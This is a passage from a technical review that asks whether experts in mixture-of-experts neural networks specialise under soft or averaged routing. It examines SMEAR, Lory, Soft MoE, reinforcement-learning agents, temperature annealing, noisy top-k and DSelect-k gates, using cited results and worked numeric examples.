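| Top-1 routing | 78.2 | 85.8 | 60.0 |

Merging expert parameters with SMEAR nearly matched output averaging with much less computation, and it beat top-1 routing on both tasks. SMEAR's lead over the single large expert is less certain on language than on images. About nine-tenths of the language lead comes from CoLA, where SMEAR scored 33.8 and the large expert 20.1, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.1 over the five runs. Because CoLA differs from the other datasets, separate experts may help most there by preventing interference, but one noisy dataset is weak evidence. On images, SMEAR beat the large expert in all six styles, with standard deviations of at most 0.4.

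Muqeeth and colleagues judged specialisation from the gate's average weights on each dataset. In one layer of the language model, most datasets had their own expert, and three that involve comparing two sentences shared one. Another layer showed routing concentration, with the gate sending most datasets to the same expert. In the image model, rough line drawings went to two experts, while clip art and sketches used all the experts about evenly. The gate therefore divided the inputs less sharply in the image model, where the advantage over a single network was more reliable.

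Concentration was worse under hard routing. In the image model, three of the four methods for training a hard gate mostly sent everything except the line drawings to a single expert. The fourth, top-1 routing, used its experts evenly in the early layers but chose one expert in the last layer.

One further result suggests some co-adaptation in the language model. Switching off each expert at random with a probability of 10% during training, which makes it harder for experts to depend on particular partners, raised SMEAR's score from 80.2 to 83.1. But it made no difference on the images, and the comparison used only one run of each model.

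### Merging in language models trained from scratch

*Lory* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) divides text into segments of 256 tokens and merges its experts once per segment, because merging separately for every token would cancel the saving in computation. The gate is a dense softmax over 8, 16 or 32 experts per layer. It computes its weights from the average token vector of the previous segment, since using the current segment would reveal the words the model has to predict.

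Developers usually build training sequences by joining unrelated documents. Zhong and colleagues say that this can leave experts under-specialised, because adjacent segments may be unrelated. If a gate uses a recipe to compute the weights for a following segment of Python code, those weights vary independently of the error that the experts need to divide among themselves.

They addressed this by using a retrieval model to find similar documents and placing them next to each other. They then trained an 8-expert mixture and a single network on both grouped and randomly ordered documents. The mixture had the lower training loss in both cases, but its lead was much larger with grouped documents and kept growing during training. This supports their explanation indirectly, since the comparison does not measure how much the experts overlapped under random ordering.

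In the model trained on grouped documents, the gate learned to weight experts differently by subject. One expert in the middle layer received extra weight on scientific papers, and the weights for papers and Python code resembled each other more than those for books and Wikipedia. In the lower layers, the weights were similar for every kind of text.

Zhong and colleagues also counted an expert as active if its weight exceeded twice the average at least once in 10 training steps, or about 40,000 segments. In their largest model, with 32 experts in each of 48 layers, about 900 of the 1,536 experts were active at the end of training. An expert that always gets an equal share and one that the gate has nearly shut off both count as inactive, although the first suggests under-specialisation and the second routing concentration.

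Zhong and colleagues trained a single network for the first 5% of the steps, then copied its feed-forward layers to create the experts. All the experts in a layer therefore started out identical, but the gate's unequal weights were enough to separate them. Models that skipped the single-network stage did worse and used far fewer experts, so a nearly symmetric start is not always harmful.

The paper also compares merging with a hard gate, under which each expert selects the segments it scores highest. With the same segments and about the same computation, merging had a lower perplexity on all five test sets, for example 16.0 versus 17.6 on books. A hard gate that routed individual tokens came closer to merging, and had a lower perplexity than merging on general web text.

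### Class-specific gates in image models

Gates can also learn clear preferences when all the experts' outputs are averaged. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026) compared a soft gate with a noisy top-2 gate, each over 8 experts, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The experts were small networks that classified each image from the output of a shared ResNet-18. Both models had penalties that encouraged even use of the experts.

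Under both gates, most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed more broadly. Neither model showed routing concentration, as expected given the penalties. The soft model reached 88.24% accuracy and the top-2 model 88.16%, compared with 87.86% for a single classifier of matched size. Rokah and colleagues describe effective specialisation as limited in this setting because the images are fairly uniform and the experts are thin.

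These preferences describe only the gate. Every model classified all its training images correctly, so the shared network probably gave the gate features that already separated the classes well. A gate can then easily assign different classes to different experts, even if each expert could classify every image. Based on the layer sizes, the experts made up only about 2% of the model's parameters.

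Fine-tuning can undo the specialisation that earlier training created. Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, built a mixture with one expert for images and one for text. They first trained on one type of data at a time to force the experts to specialise, then fine-tuned the model on images and text together.

The first stage produced specialised experts, but only at the level of whole objects. The representation captured "car", for example, but did not bind a colour to it. Fine-tuning with a standard multimodal loss then overwrote this structure, and the model's internal vectors grouped by type of data instead of by concept. Ticinovic and Han attribute this change to what they call layer-level expert collapse. It is unclear from their abstract whether the gate is dense or sparse, so the result is weaker evidence about soft routing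 than about fine-tuning. It suggests that starting with specialised experts is not enough if the later loss does not favour specialisation.

### Adapters, recommenders and robots

Some designs try to make experts differ by giving them different structures. Dalaq and Behzad did this in an adapter for referring image segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that a sentence describes (*Spatio-Semantic Expert Routing Architecture with Mixture-of-Experts for Referring Image Segmentation*, 2026). A softmax gate blends a "boundary" expert, meant to sharpen edges, with a "spatial" expert, meant to make regions consistent. But both experts apply a learned 3×3 filter to each channel, and their formulas differ mainly in where the unfiltered input enters. Nothing in the formulas makes the boundary expert detect edges. Dalaq and Behzad chose soft routing here for stability and used top-k routing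 in a later module to encourage specialisation.

Recommender systems often have several prediction tasks, with a separate gate for each task over a shared set of experts. *Beyond a Single Story* (2026) reports the average weights of such a model on 13,027 TripAdvisor test samples:

| Gate | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanliness | 0.984 | | |
| Rooms | 0.988 | | |
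| Location | | 0.750 | |
| Service | | | 0.993 |
| Overall rating | 0.212 | 0.346 | 0.442 |

(For the first four gates, the table gives only the largest weight.) The gates here are dense, but three of the four attribute gates behave almost like hard ones. The division among experts is easier to find than in most mixtures because each task has its own gate, which does not have to infer the task from the input. Adding experts beyond three brought smaller performance gains and split attributes that one expert had handled among several, rather than creating new specialities.

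Other papers on such systems mention collapse as a known problem. *SMES* (2026) describes a recommender that uses normalisation and masks to prevent it, and *CoRDE* (2026) describes mixtures for robot manipulation as often falling into winner-takes-all routing. Both papers are describing earlier work here, not presenting new measurements.

Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Different*, measured overlap in robot policies. The policies are diffusion models, which start from a random sequence of actions and remove the noise step by step. Each expert predicts the noise, a router weights the predictions, and the loss applies only to their weighted sum. The routing is dense because every expert contributes, although the weights in this version can be negative.

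With four experts, the average cosine similarity between their predictions was 0.98 on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 0.97 on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. The effective rank, which would be 1 for four identical experts and 4 for four fully distinct ones, was 1.07 on RLBench and 1.12 on RoboCasa. This is the clearest case of under-specialisation among these studies because it compares the experts' outputs directly.

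The overlap was less extreme with more experts on a different benchmark. On 25 tasks from LIBERO-90, eight experts had an effective rank of 4.56, and five of them made similar predictions. Some similarity is expected, because experts that all predict the same noise will produce similar vectors even if they differ in useful details.

### Does the overlap reduce accuracy?

A mixture can beat a single network for reasons unrelated to specialisation, the simplest being that it has more parameters. The comparisons above use single networks of very different sizes:

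| Task and measure | Mixture | Single network | Size of the single network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, error | 3.8% | 9.6% | One expert, about 1/24 of the mixture's parameters |
| CIFAR-100, error | 46.0% | 57.5% | One expert out of 20 |
| Books, perplexity | 16.0 | 18.0 | Same active parameters, 0.3 billion |
| Books, perplexity | 16.0 | 13.6 | Similar total parameters, 1.5 billion against 1.8 billion |
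| DomainNet, accuracy | 62.0% | 60.8% | Same total parameters |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.2% | 87.9% | Same total parameters |

The first two rows come from *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, this time with all 60,000 training digits. The mixture has a large advantage in these rows, but it would have one even if the division of labour contributed nothing. The books rows show how much the choice of single network for comparison matters. On books and the four other test sets, the 8-expert model of Zhong and colleagues beats a single network that takes about as much computation to run, but clearly loses to one with a similar number of parameters. That larger network needs roughly five times as much computation per token, so the mixture saves computation but uses its parameters less effectively. In the DomainNet and CIFAR-10 comparisons, where the parameter counts match,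 the mixture leads by about one percentage point and 0.4 points respectively, and the CIFAR-10 study doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

Testing whether overlap itself reduces accuracy requires changing the overlap while keeping the model the same. Laprevotte and colleagues did this by adding a loss term that penalises similar predictions.

| Benchmark | Single diffusion policy | Mixture, no penalty | Mixture, best penalty |
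| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLBench, 4 experts | 44.8% | 56.1% | 55.3% |
| RoboCasa, 4 experts | 15.2% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| LIBERO-90, 8 experts | 16.4% | 15.5% | 19.0% |

On RLBench, a mixture of four nearly identical experts succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the single policy, and making the experts different did not help. Specialisation therefore cannot explain that mixture's advantage. On RoboCasa and LIBERO-90, reducing the overlap between experts did raise the success rate. But the strongest overlap penalty on LIBERO-90 cut the success rate to 8.7%, even though the experts became still more distinct.

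The separated experts also did not fully specialise. On RoboCasa, one expert came to control the robot's base and another its gripper, but the router's weights settled at 0.25 for every expert, whatever the input. The experts divided the parts of the output between them without the router selecting among them.

Whether dividing inputs among experts would help depends on the task. He and colleagues show that top-1 routing is statistically attractive when a single expert is best in each region of the inputs, and that averaging is necessary when the best prediction in a region blends several experts. The rule-based tasks are of the first kind, which is why the advantage of the given division grew with the number of rules. DomainNet looks closer to the second, since averaging all the experts' outputs reached 62.9%, compared with 61.4% for giving each style of picture its own expert. Forcing a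 division can do harm, as in the CIFAR-100 mixture whose balancing penalty increased both the mutual information and the error.

Overlap is more clearly harmful when someone wants to use an expert by itself. In a simple test, Laprevotte and colleagues trained a model with two experts to plan paths across a plane. The full model always succeeded, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, both experts pointed towards the goal, and one expert used alone succeeded on 16% of problems that required only horizontal or only vertical movement. With the penalty, one expert learned horizontal movement and the other vertical, and the success rate of a single expert rose to as much as 97%.

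## Do experts specialise when tokens are averaged too, as in Soft MoE?

Soft MoE gives its experts weighted averages of tokens instead of individual tokens, so it is hard to say which tokens an expert handles. The experts can still specialise in a looser sense if they receive different averages and learn to process them differently.

### Two softmaxes over one table of scores

Puigcerver and colleagues designed the layer for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. The layer has $n$ experts with $p$ input slots each. Every slot $j$ has a learned parameter vector $\phi_j$, and the score of token $x_i$ for that slot is the dot product $x_i \cdot \phi_j$. The layer normalises this table of scores in two directions:

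$$D_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot \phi_j)}{\sum_{i'} \exp(x_{i'} \cdot \phi_j)}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot \phi_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(x_i \cdot \phi_{j'})}.$$

The dispatch weights $D$ come from a softmax over the tokens, so they add up to one for each slot. The combine weights $C$ come from a softmax over the slots, so they add up to one for each token. The layer fills the slots, runs the experts and builds the output tokens:

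$$\tilde x_j = \sum_i D_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \tilde y_j = f_{e(j)}(\tilde x_j), \qquad y_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, \tilde y_j,$$

where $e(j)$ is the expert that owns slot $j$. A residual connection then adds $y_i$ to the original token.

In a small example, the three tokens are the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and there are two experts with one slot each. The slot parameters are 2 and −2. Expert 1 multiplies its input by 10, and expert 2 multiplies its input by 2.

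| Token | Scores for slots 1 and 2 | Dispatch weights | Combine weights | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, −2 | 0.867, 0.016 | 0.982, 0.018 | 8.33 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.117, 0.117 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.40 |
| −1 | −2, 2 | 0.016, 0.867 | 0.018, 0.982 | −1.52 |

Slot 1 holds $0.867 \times 1 + 0.117 \times 0 + 0.016 \times (-1) = 0.851$, and slot 2 holds −0.851. The experts return 8.51 and −1.70, and each output token is a blend of those two numbers. If the middle token changes from 0 to 1, slot 1 rises to 0.982 and the output for the first token rises from 8.33 to 9.61, even though the first token itself has not changed.

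Soft MoE's combine step is an ordinary soft gate. The new dispatch step gives every expert a full set of slots whatever the combine weights are, so Puigcerver and colleagues describe the layer as immune to unbalanced experts. But in a model with 128 experts, they found that some had 3 to 14 times as much influence on the output tokens as others, depending on the layer.

Soft MoE also restricts how experts can offset each other's changes under the blended loss. In the example, raising expert 1's output by 0.018 and lowering expert 2's by 0.982 leaves the first output token unchanged but lowers the last one by 0.96. If there are no more slots than tokens, and the tokens' combine weights differ enough, any change in the experts' outputs changes at least one output token. But the loss compares only the model's final prediction with the image's label, so changes to individual tokens can still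 cancel out later in the network.

Wide models also need their routing scores corrected, because layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, makes the scores grow with the square root of the token dimension. Going from 384 to 1,664 dimensions roughly doubles them, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Without a correction, the largest weights in the widest model climbed towards 1 at high learning rates, and accuracy fell severely. Soft MoE can therefore drift towards hard routing by itself. Puigcerver and colleagues prevented this drift by scaling tokens and slot parameters to length one and multiplying the scores by a trainable number that acts as an inverse temperature.

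### Mixing that ignores the content

Puigcerver and colleagues do not claim that their experts specialise, but one of their experiments limits how much specialisation could matter. They trained versions of a small vision transformer with 256 experts, replacing learned weights with fixed ones. JFT-4B is Google's private collection of about 4 billion labelled images. The ImageNet score comes from a new classifier trained on 10 images per class while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

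| Dispatch | Combine | JFT-4B precision | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | Learned | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| Learned | Uniform | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Uniform | Learned | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| Uniform | Uniform | 51.8% | 70.0% |
| Token 1 to expert 1, token 2 to expert 2, and so on | Same | 51.5% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary transformer, no experts | | 48.3% | 62.3% |

With uniform dispatch and uniform combining, all 256 experts receive the same average token, and the layer weights their outputs equally. They cannot specialise, because the routing does not depend on the image, and they differ only because they started from different random parameters. Yet this version beats the ordinary transformer on ImageNet by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the full Soft MoE. Much of its 7.7-point gain may come from having roughly fifty times as many parameters.

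The other 4.8 points require weights that depend on the tokens. Specialisation could account for at most about that much here, and probably less, because a learned average can summarise an image better than a plain one even if all the experts process it the same way. In the row where tokens are assigned by position, each expert could instead specialise in one place in the image, but that version did slightly worse than plain averaging.

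### Slots that converge

Puigcerver and colleagues found that one slot per expert tends to work best. Two experts with one slot each did better than one expert with two slots, although both need about the same computation. When they gave each expert 4 or 16 slots, the parameter vectors of an expert's slots became nearly parallel, so the expert processed almost the same average several times. They call this the "lazy experts" problem and suspect that a single expert isn't flexible enough to handle very different slots.

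Each expert seems to settle on one kind of average, which is mildly encouraging for specialisation. When each expert had only one slot, the slots showed no clear relationship to each other. But slot parameters describe only the routing.

In a small model with 196 tokens per image, a few slots computed averages that took 90% of their weight from 20 to 25 tokens, while other slots spread their weight much more evenly. Puigcerver and colleagues also show eight slots that focus on different parts of a picture, which they say they picked by hand from 128 to highlight the differences.

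In Puigcerver and colleagues' largest type of model, each slot in the last two layers was close to a uniform average of all the tokens, so every expert processed roughly the same input. The combine weights were far from uniform, and they conclude that the experts' parameters are not redundant.

The weights alone don't support that conclusion, because identical experts can also have very different combine weights. If a slot weights all tokens equally, all tokens must have the same score for it. If every slot does this, all tokens also have the same combine weights, because those are computed from the same scores. The layer then adds nearly the same vector to every token in the image. In those last layers, Soft MoE is close to an ordinary soft-routed mixture that takes the average token as its input and makes one routing choice per image.

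*Bright 4B* (2025), a model for outlining structures in 3D microscope images, uses a Soft MoE layer partly on the rationale that soft routing encourages experts to specialise in thin rims, dense chromatin and out-of-focus planes without leaving any expert dead. The design gives some support to the claim about dead experts, because every slot is always full, but it does not ensure specialisation, as the uniform last layers of Puigcerver and colleagues' model illustrate.

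### One expert cannot recover what averaging removes

*Beyond Parameter Count* proves that a Soft MoE layer with a single expert, however large, cannot represent the norm of its input (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

Suppose the tokens are two-dimensional and the expert has one slot, with parameter vector (1, 0). The tokens (0, 1) and (0, −1) both score 0, so the slot weights them equally and their average is (0, 0). The tokens (0, 100) and (0, −100) also score 0 and average to (0, 0). The expert must therefore return the same output for both pairs, although the tokens in the second pair have a hundred times the norm. Changing the slot's parameters does not help, because there is always a direction perpendicular to them.

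The paper concludes that Soft MoE's success cannot come from many small experts jointly imitating one large one, and that good representation power requires several experts. But adding experts does not by itself remove the problem in the example. If there are fewer slots in total than token dimensions, some direction is perpendicular to every slot's parameters, and opposite tokens along that direction cancel when they are averaged into each slot, before any expert runs. The small Soft MoE with 128 experts has one slot per expert and 384-dimensional tokens, so its Soft MoE layers on their own cannot represent the norm either.

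The theorem also does not apply to layers with residual connections, which carry the original tokens around the averaging step. Soft MoE transformers have these connections, so the theorem implies little about their accuracy, and it isn't about whether their experts specialise.

### The best subset of experts

*Beyond Parameter Count* defines specialisation as the ability of a small subset of experts to predict a given input's label without the others. It tests for this by training Soft MoE models with different numbers of experts but the same total number of parameters to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each test image, it then searches for a subset, a quarter of the experts in size, that classifies the image correctly.

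| Experts | Experts kept | Possible subsets | Accuracy of a random subset | Accuracy of the best subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 46.57% | 94.69% |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 51.95% | 99.90% |
| 16 | 4 | 1,820 | 58.94% | 100.00% |

The search uses the correct label to choose the subset of experts, so an image counts as a success if any possible subset gets it right. The number of possible subsets rises from 4 to 1,820 as the experts become smaller and more numerous. This may be why almost every image appears to have its own specialists, and why the pattern appears more reliable with more, smaller experts.

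The accuracy of the best subset would rise with the number of experts even if no expert had a speciality. Suppose that each subset's chance of being right on an image equals the accuracy of a random subset, and that different subsets succeed independently. At least one subset would then be right on $1 - (1 - 0.4657)^4 = 91.9\%$ of images with 4 experts, and on more than 99.99% with 8 or 16. Subsets that share experts are not independent, so a more cautious calculation counts only four subsets with no expert in common. It gives 91.9%, 94.7% and 97.2% for the models with 4, 8 and 16 experts.

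The paper acknowledges in an appendix that exhaustive search can raise accuracy by itself. The results do show that the experts are not identical, since the best subset would then be no better than a random one. But very small differences between experts are enough for the best subset to beat a random one. For example, if ten experts ignored the image and each always answered a different digit from 0 to 9, choosing the best expert for each image would give perfect accuracy.

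With 4 experts, the measured 94.69% is slightly above the 91.9% expected if the experts succeeded independently, so their errors overlap a little less than chance would predict. This could be a weak sign of specialisation. It could also be because training corrected only the experts' combined output, which could leave individual experts biased towards particular digits when run alone.

A selection rule that does not use the label avoids this problem. The rule in *Beyond Parameter Count* adds up each expert's combine weights over an image's tokens and keeps the experts with the largest totals. In the changed example above, with tokens 1, 1 and −1, the totals are 1.98 for expert 1 and 1.02 for expert 2, so the rule would keep expert 1.

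The rule worked best in models with many small experts. The 2025 journal version of *Beyond Parameter Count* reports that, on ImageNet, a model using only an eighth of its experts kept 99% of the accuracy it had with all of them. The rule adds little computation, since the layer calculates the combine weights anyway, and it could make a trained model need less computation to run.

This is better evidence than the digit experiment because the model has to find the subset itself. It shows that the combine weights identify experts that matter for an image, but not that different images need different experts. The rule would do just as well if the same eighth of the experts had the largest weights on every image, which would be routing concentration. Comparing the rule with random subsets can't distinguish concentration from specialisation, but comparing it with the best fixed subset would.

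In the CIFAR experiments, the network learned to bypass its experts through the residual connections, so the experimenters removed those connections. All the information then had to pass through the expert layer, which forced the network to use its experts. This made the experiment possible, but it also made the model less like the Soft MoE transformers in normal use.

### Playing Atari with one expert or several

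Reinforcement-learning researchers have more thoroughly compared using many experts with using one. Their agents often perform worse when the networks get bigger. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* reported that Soft MoE reverses this for agents that play Atari games. These agents process the screen with convolutional layers, then flatten the result into one vector and pass it to a dense layer. The experimenters replaced that dense layer with a Soft MoE layer and treated each screen position as a token.

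Each agent trained on 20 games for 200 million steps, with five runs per game. Going from 1 expert to 8 raised the performance of an agent called Rainbow by 20%, whereas making its original dense layer 8 times as wide lowered performance by about 40%. Replacing the learned slot parameters with random ones made the agent worse, so the learned mixing helped. Top-1 routing also helped Rainbow, but adding more experts didn't improve it further.

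The agents kept their performance when the experimenters divided each expert's width by the number of experts. The experimenters suggested that the benefit came largely from structured sparsity, meaning that each part of the input uses only part of the network. However, even a single expert improved on the original Rainbow agent, which does not fit this explanation well.

Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed up on that result in *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL*. They removed or changed one component of the layer at a time, mostly in a Rainbow agent with 4 experts.

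Having few slots could force each expert to concentrate on certain tokens. To test this, Sokar and colleagues gave every expert as many slots as there were tokens, and performance hardly changed. They concluded that specialisation is not a major factor in the layer's success. The test is indirect, because the experts could still compute different things even if the limit on slots doesn't affect performance.

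The main experiment compared 4 experts with a single expert 4 times as wide. The single expert performed as well on the 20 games and on the full set of 60. The result also held with an older type of convolutional network and on a separate set of games called Procgen. Performance was still comparable when the single expert had only 10% of the usual number of slots, or even just one. With one expert and one slot, the combine weights are all 1 and the layer has no routing between experts, so the agent's advantage must come from something else.

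Sokar and colleagues traced most of the advantage to the tokens. In a simplified version of Rainbow, they left out the experts, kept the screen positions separate and summed or averaged the features over them before the final layer. This could improve performance significantly. Of the token types they tried, shuffling the convolutional output before dividing it into tokens gave the worst result, which suggests that flattening hurts because it discards the spatial layout. Weighted averaging of the tokens improved performance further.

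The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the 20% improvement is for 8 experts over one expert of normal width, while Sokar and colleagues' comparison allows the single expert to grow. The results with narrow experts are stronger evidence for using several. Eight experts at an eighth of the width have about as many parameters as one normal expert, yet they did about as well as eight full-sized ones. This may mean that several small experts use parameters more efficiently, as *Beyond Parameter Count* argues. It would not show that the experts divide the screen or the game between them.

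The findings depend on the agent. For DQN, an older and simpler agent than Rainbow, the single wide expert did not significantly improve on the original network, and the gains from four experts were also limited. For DER, a variant of Rainbow that learns from less data, one wide expert again matched four.

Sokar and colleagues tried to make the redundant experts more useful by periodically resetting their parameters to new random values, or by shrinking the parameters and adding noise. They did this to all 4 experts in some runs and only to those with the most inactive neurons in others. Both methods helped DER, where resetting some experts worked better than resetting all of them, and shrinking and adding noise to all the experts gave the largest gain.

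In Rainbow, the same treatments lowered performance. Resetting a redundant expert should have little effect, so the drop suggests that not all of Rainbow's experts were dispensable, even though one wide expert could replace them. Co-adaptation would explain this, but so would experts that each fitted part of one large function. Sokar and colleagues' scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would require running the experts separately on the same slots.

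## Which gates prevent averaging, and what do they cost?

Experts can cancel each other's errors only on inputs where at least two of them have substantial weight. Several gate designs prevent this by giving almost all the weight to one expert, but most of them also make it harder for a low-weight expert to gain weight. A design that prevents co-adaptation can therefore cause routing concentration instead.

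### Lowering the temperature

Suppose a gate scores one of four experts 1 point above the other three, which are tied. The top expert's weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/\tau}}.$$

| Temperature | Weight on the top expert | Weight on each other expert | Sensitivity of the top weight to its own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.249 |
| 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.0014 |

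The last column is the derivative $p(1-p)/\tau$, which scales the gradient that the gate receives.

Cooling the gate also changes what the top expert learns. If that expert returns $f_1$ and the other three return $m$ on average, the error of the blend is

$$t - y = (t - f_1) + (1-p)(f_1 - m).$$

The first term is the top expert's own error, and the second is interference from the others. The interference is 52% of the gap between $f_1$ and $m$ at temperature 1, 5% at 0.25, and about 0.01% at 0.1. At low temperatures, the blended loss therefore corrects the top expert almost as the competitive loss would. The other three experts learn very little from this input, which does no harm if each of them has the top score on other inputs.

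A fixed temperature doesn't limit the weights, because the gate can compensate by learning larger or smaller scores. It mainly changes how fast the gate learns. Under plain gradient descent, the scaled scores $s/\tau$ move $1/\tau^2$ times as fast as at temperature 1, because both the gradient and the resulting change in the scores are divided by $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.25, they move 16 times as fast. In the earlier two-group toy example, where two experts return constants for the targets +1 and −1, equal learning rates at temperature 1 led to experts at ±1.41 and a favoured weight of 0.854. At 0.25, the experts end at ±1.05 and the favoured weight is 0.974. With an Adam-family optimiser, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the scaled scores would move about 4 times as fast at 0.25 as at temperature 1.

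The extra speed can also make training unstable. Rastegar's growth factor for a nearly balanced gate, $1 + \epsilon\lambda/\tau$, also applies in directions where $\lambda$ is negative. The parameters should shrink in those directions, but at a low enough temperature the factor becomes negative and the steps overshoot. A learning rate that works at temperature 1 may therefore be too high at 0.1.

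### Inputs near a tie are still averaged

Two experts with exactly the same score get the same weight at any temperature. Rastegar worked out how much this matters for a whole model. If $\Delta$ is the margin between the two highest scores for an input, the experts below the top score together get a weight of at most $(N-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. In the four-expert example at temperature 0.25, this bound is 0.055 and the actual weight is 0.052. Soft and hard routing therefore differ noticeably only on inputs whose margin is within a few multiples of $\tau$.

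Suppose the targets and expert outputs are bounded and, for every gate considered, the share of inputs with a margin below $t$ is at most $Ct^\alpha$. Rastegar proves that the errors of the soft and hard models then differ by at most a constant times $\tau^\alpha$. With smooth scores and inputs spread smoothly around the boundary, $\alpha$ is typically 1, so halving the temperature roughly halves the gap.

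Rastegar checked this with two linear experts and Gaussian inputs, using a hard-gated model to generate the targets, so hard routing had no error. Lowering the gate's temperature from 0.6 to 0.02 reduced the soft model's error from 0.339 to 0.012. A second experiment kept the temperature at 0.10 and moved only the boundary between the experts, from the centre of the inputs to a sparse region 2.25 standard deviations away. The share of inputs with a margin below $2\tau$ fell from 15.9% to 1.3%, and the gap between soft and hard routing fell from 0.061 to 0.005. Temperature alone therefore does not determine how close a soft gate is to a hard one.

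Rastegar also proves that, under the same conditions and with parameters confined to a bounded region, the best soft models approach the best hard models as the temperature falls. In a hard top-1 model only one expert answers each input, so a pair like $2x$ and $-2x$ cannot be optimal. However, the theorem describes the best solutions, not the ones that gradient descent reaches. Its condition on margins also fails in the symmetric state, where the experts' scores are tied for every input. Lowering the temperature cannot start specialisation from that state, though it can sharpen specialisation that has already begun.

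### Annealing from a dense gate to a sparse one

A gate can start at a high temperature, so that every expert learns from every input, and then cool during training. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed such a schedule for language models in *EvoMoE* after observing a top-1 gate trained from scratch. In a 24-layer model with 16 experts in every second layer, the gate at first sent most tokens to a single expert. The loads evened out after hundreds of steps, but the expert that received the word "the" kept changing for much longer.

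Their method has four steps:

1. Train one shared expert per layer for the first 10,000 of 200,000 steps.
2. Copy it 16 times, and set a different random part of each copy's weights to zero so that the copies differ.
3. Add random noise to the gate's scores and lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.3 over 5,000 steps. Skip any expert whose weight is below 0.001, without rescaling the rest.
4. Switch to top-1 routing, weighting the chosen expert's output as Switch Transformer does.

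The threshold makes the gate sparser as the temperature falls. An expert's weight always falls below 0.001 once its score trails the top score by $6.9\tau$, which is 13.8 points at a temperature of 2.0 but only 2.1 points at 0.3. While the gate is dense, it receives a gradient from all the experts on each token, so training can compare them directly. After the switch, each token trains only the chosen expert.

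The model reached a perplexity of 12.24, compared with 13.12 for the top-1 gate of Switch Transformer, 12.45 to 12.91 for three other sparse methods, and 14.92 for an ordinary network needing the same computation per token. Miao and colleagues also removed one phase at a time in English-to-German translation. The full method scored 29.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the shared expert left the score at 29.6, but removing the dense phase lowered it to 28.7, close to Switch Transformer's 28.4. The annealing therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

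The dense phase uses more computation per step, but training needed less computation overall to reach the same quality, 82% of Switch Transformer's with 4 experts and 75% with 16. These results show that the experts became more useful to the model, but not whether they divided the work better or were better-trained generalists.

### Top-k with noise

Designers often add noise to a top-k gate, as Dalaq and Behzad did in their image-segmentation model. If $r_i$ is the raw score of expert $i$, the gate computes

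$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i + \varepsilon_i}{\tau}, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

keeps the $k$ largest values and applies a softmax to them. The model uses noise only during training.

Noise gives lower-ranked experts a chance to learn. In the four-expert example with $k = 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring expert is selected about 55% of the time, and each of the others about 15%. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the top-scoring expert is selected about 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature does not make its selection more likely, because the temperature divides both the score and the noise.

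Experts can still co-adapt when the gate keeps $k > 1$ of them, because the blended loss still has $k-1$ free directions, down from $N-1$. Each expert has to produce the output alone only when $k = 1$.

The weights also jump when two experts swap places at the cut-off. Suppose $k = 2$ and the scores are 1, 0.01 and 0. The second expert has a weight of 0.27 and the third has none. If the second expert's score falls by 0.02, its weight drops to zero and the third expert's rises to 0.27. *DSelect-k* (Hazimeh, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) recorded such jumps until the end of a training run of about 100,000 steps on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

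Dalaq and Behzad used top-$k$ routing to encourage specialisation in a module with four experts of different structure. They varied $k$ from 1 to 4 on the RefCOCO dataset. Using a single expert gave the worst results on every test split, and the gains beyond two experts were small. They chose $k = 4$ for their final model, which makes the "sparse" gate a soft gate with noise, since every expert gets a non-zero weight. Averaging all four experts worked at least as well overall as selecting fewer.

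### Differentiable selection

DSelect-k, the gate that Hazimeh and colleagues designed, selects at most $k$ experts without the jumps. It represents the choice of an expert as a binary number and makes the digits continuous. With four experts, a selector needs two digits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and passes each through the function

$$S(t) = -\frac{2}{\gamma^3}t^3 + \frac{3}{2\gamma}t + \frac12 \quad \text{for } |t| \le \gamma/2,$$

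which is exactly 0 below this range and exactly 1 above it. The weights of the four experts are

$$(1-S_1)(1-S_2), \quad S_1(1-S_2), \quad (1-S_1)S_2, \quad S_1S_2.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and digits of 0.25 and −0.25, the weights are 0.13, 0.71, 0.02 and 0.13. With digits of 0.5 and −0.5, they are exactly 0, 1, 0 and 0. To choose several experts, the gate combines $k$ of these selectors with softmax weights. A penalty on each selector's entropy pushes it towards a single expert.

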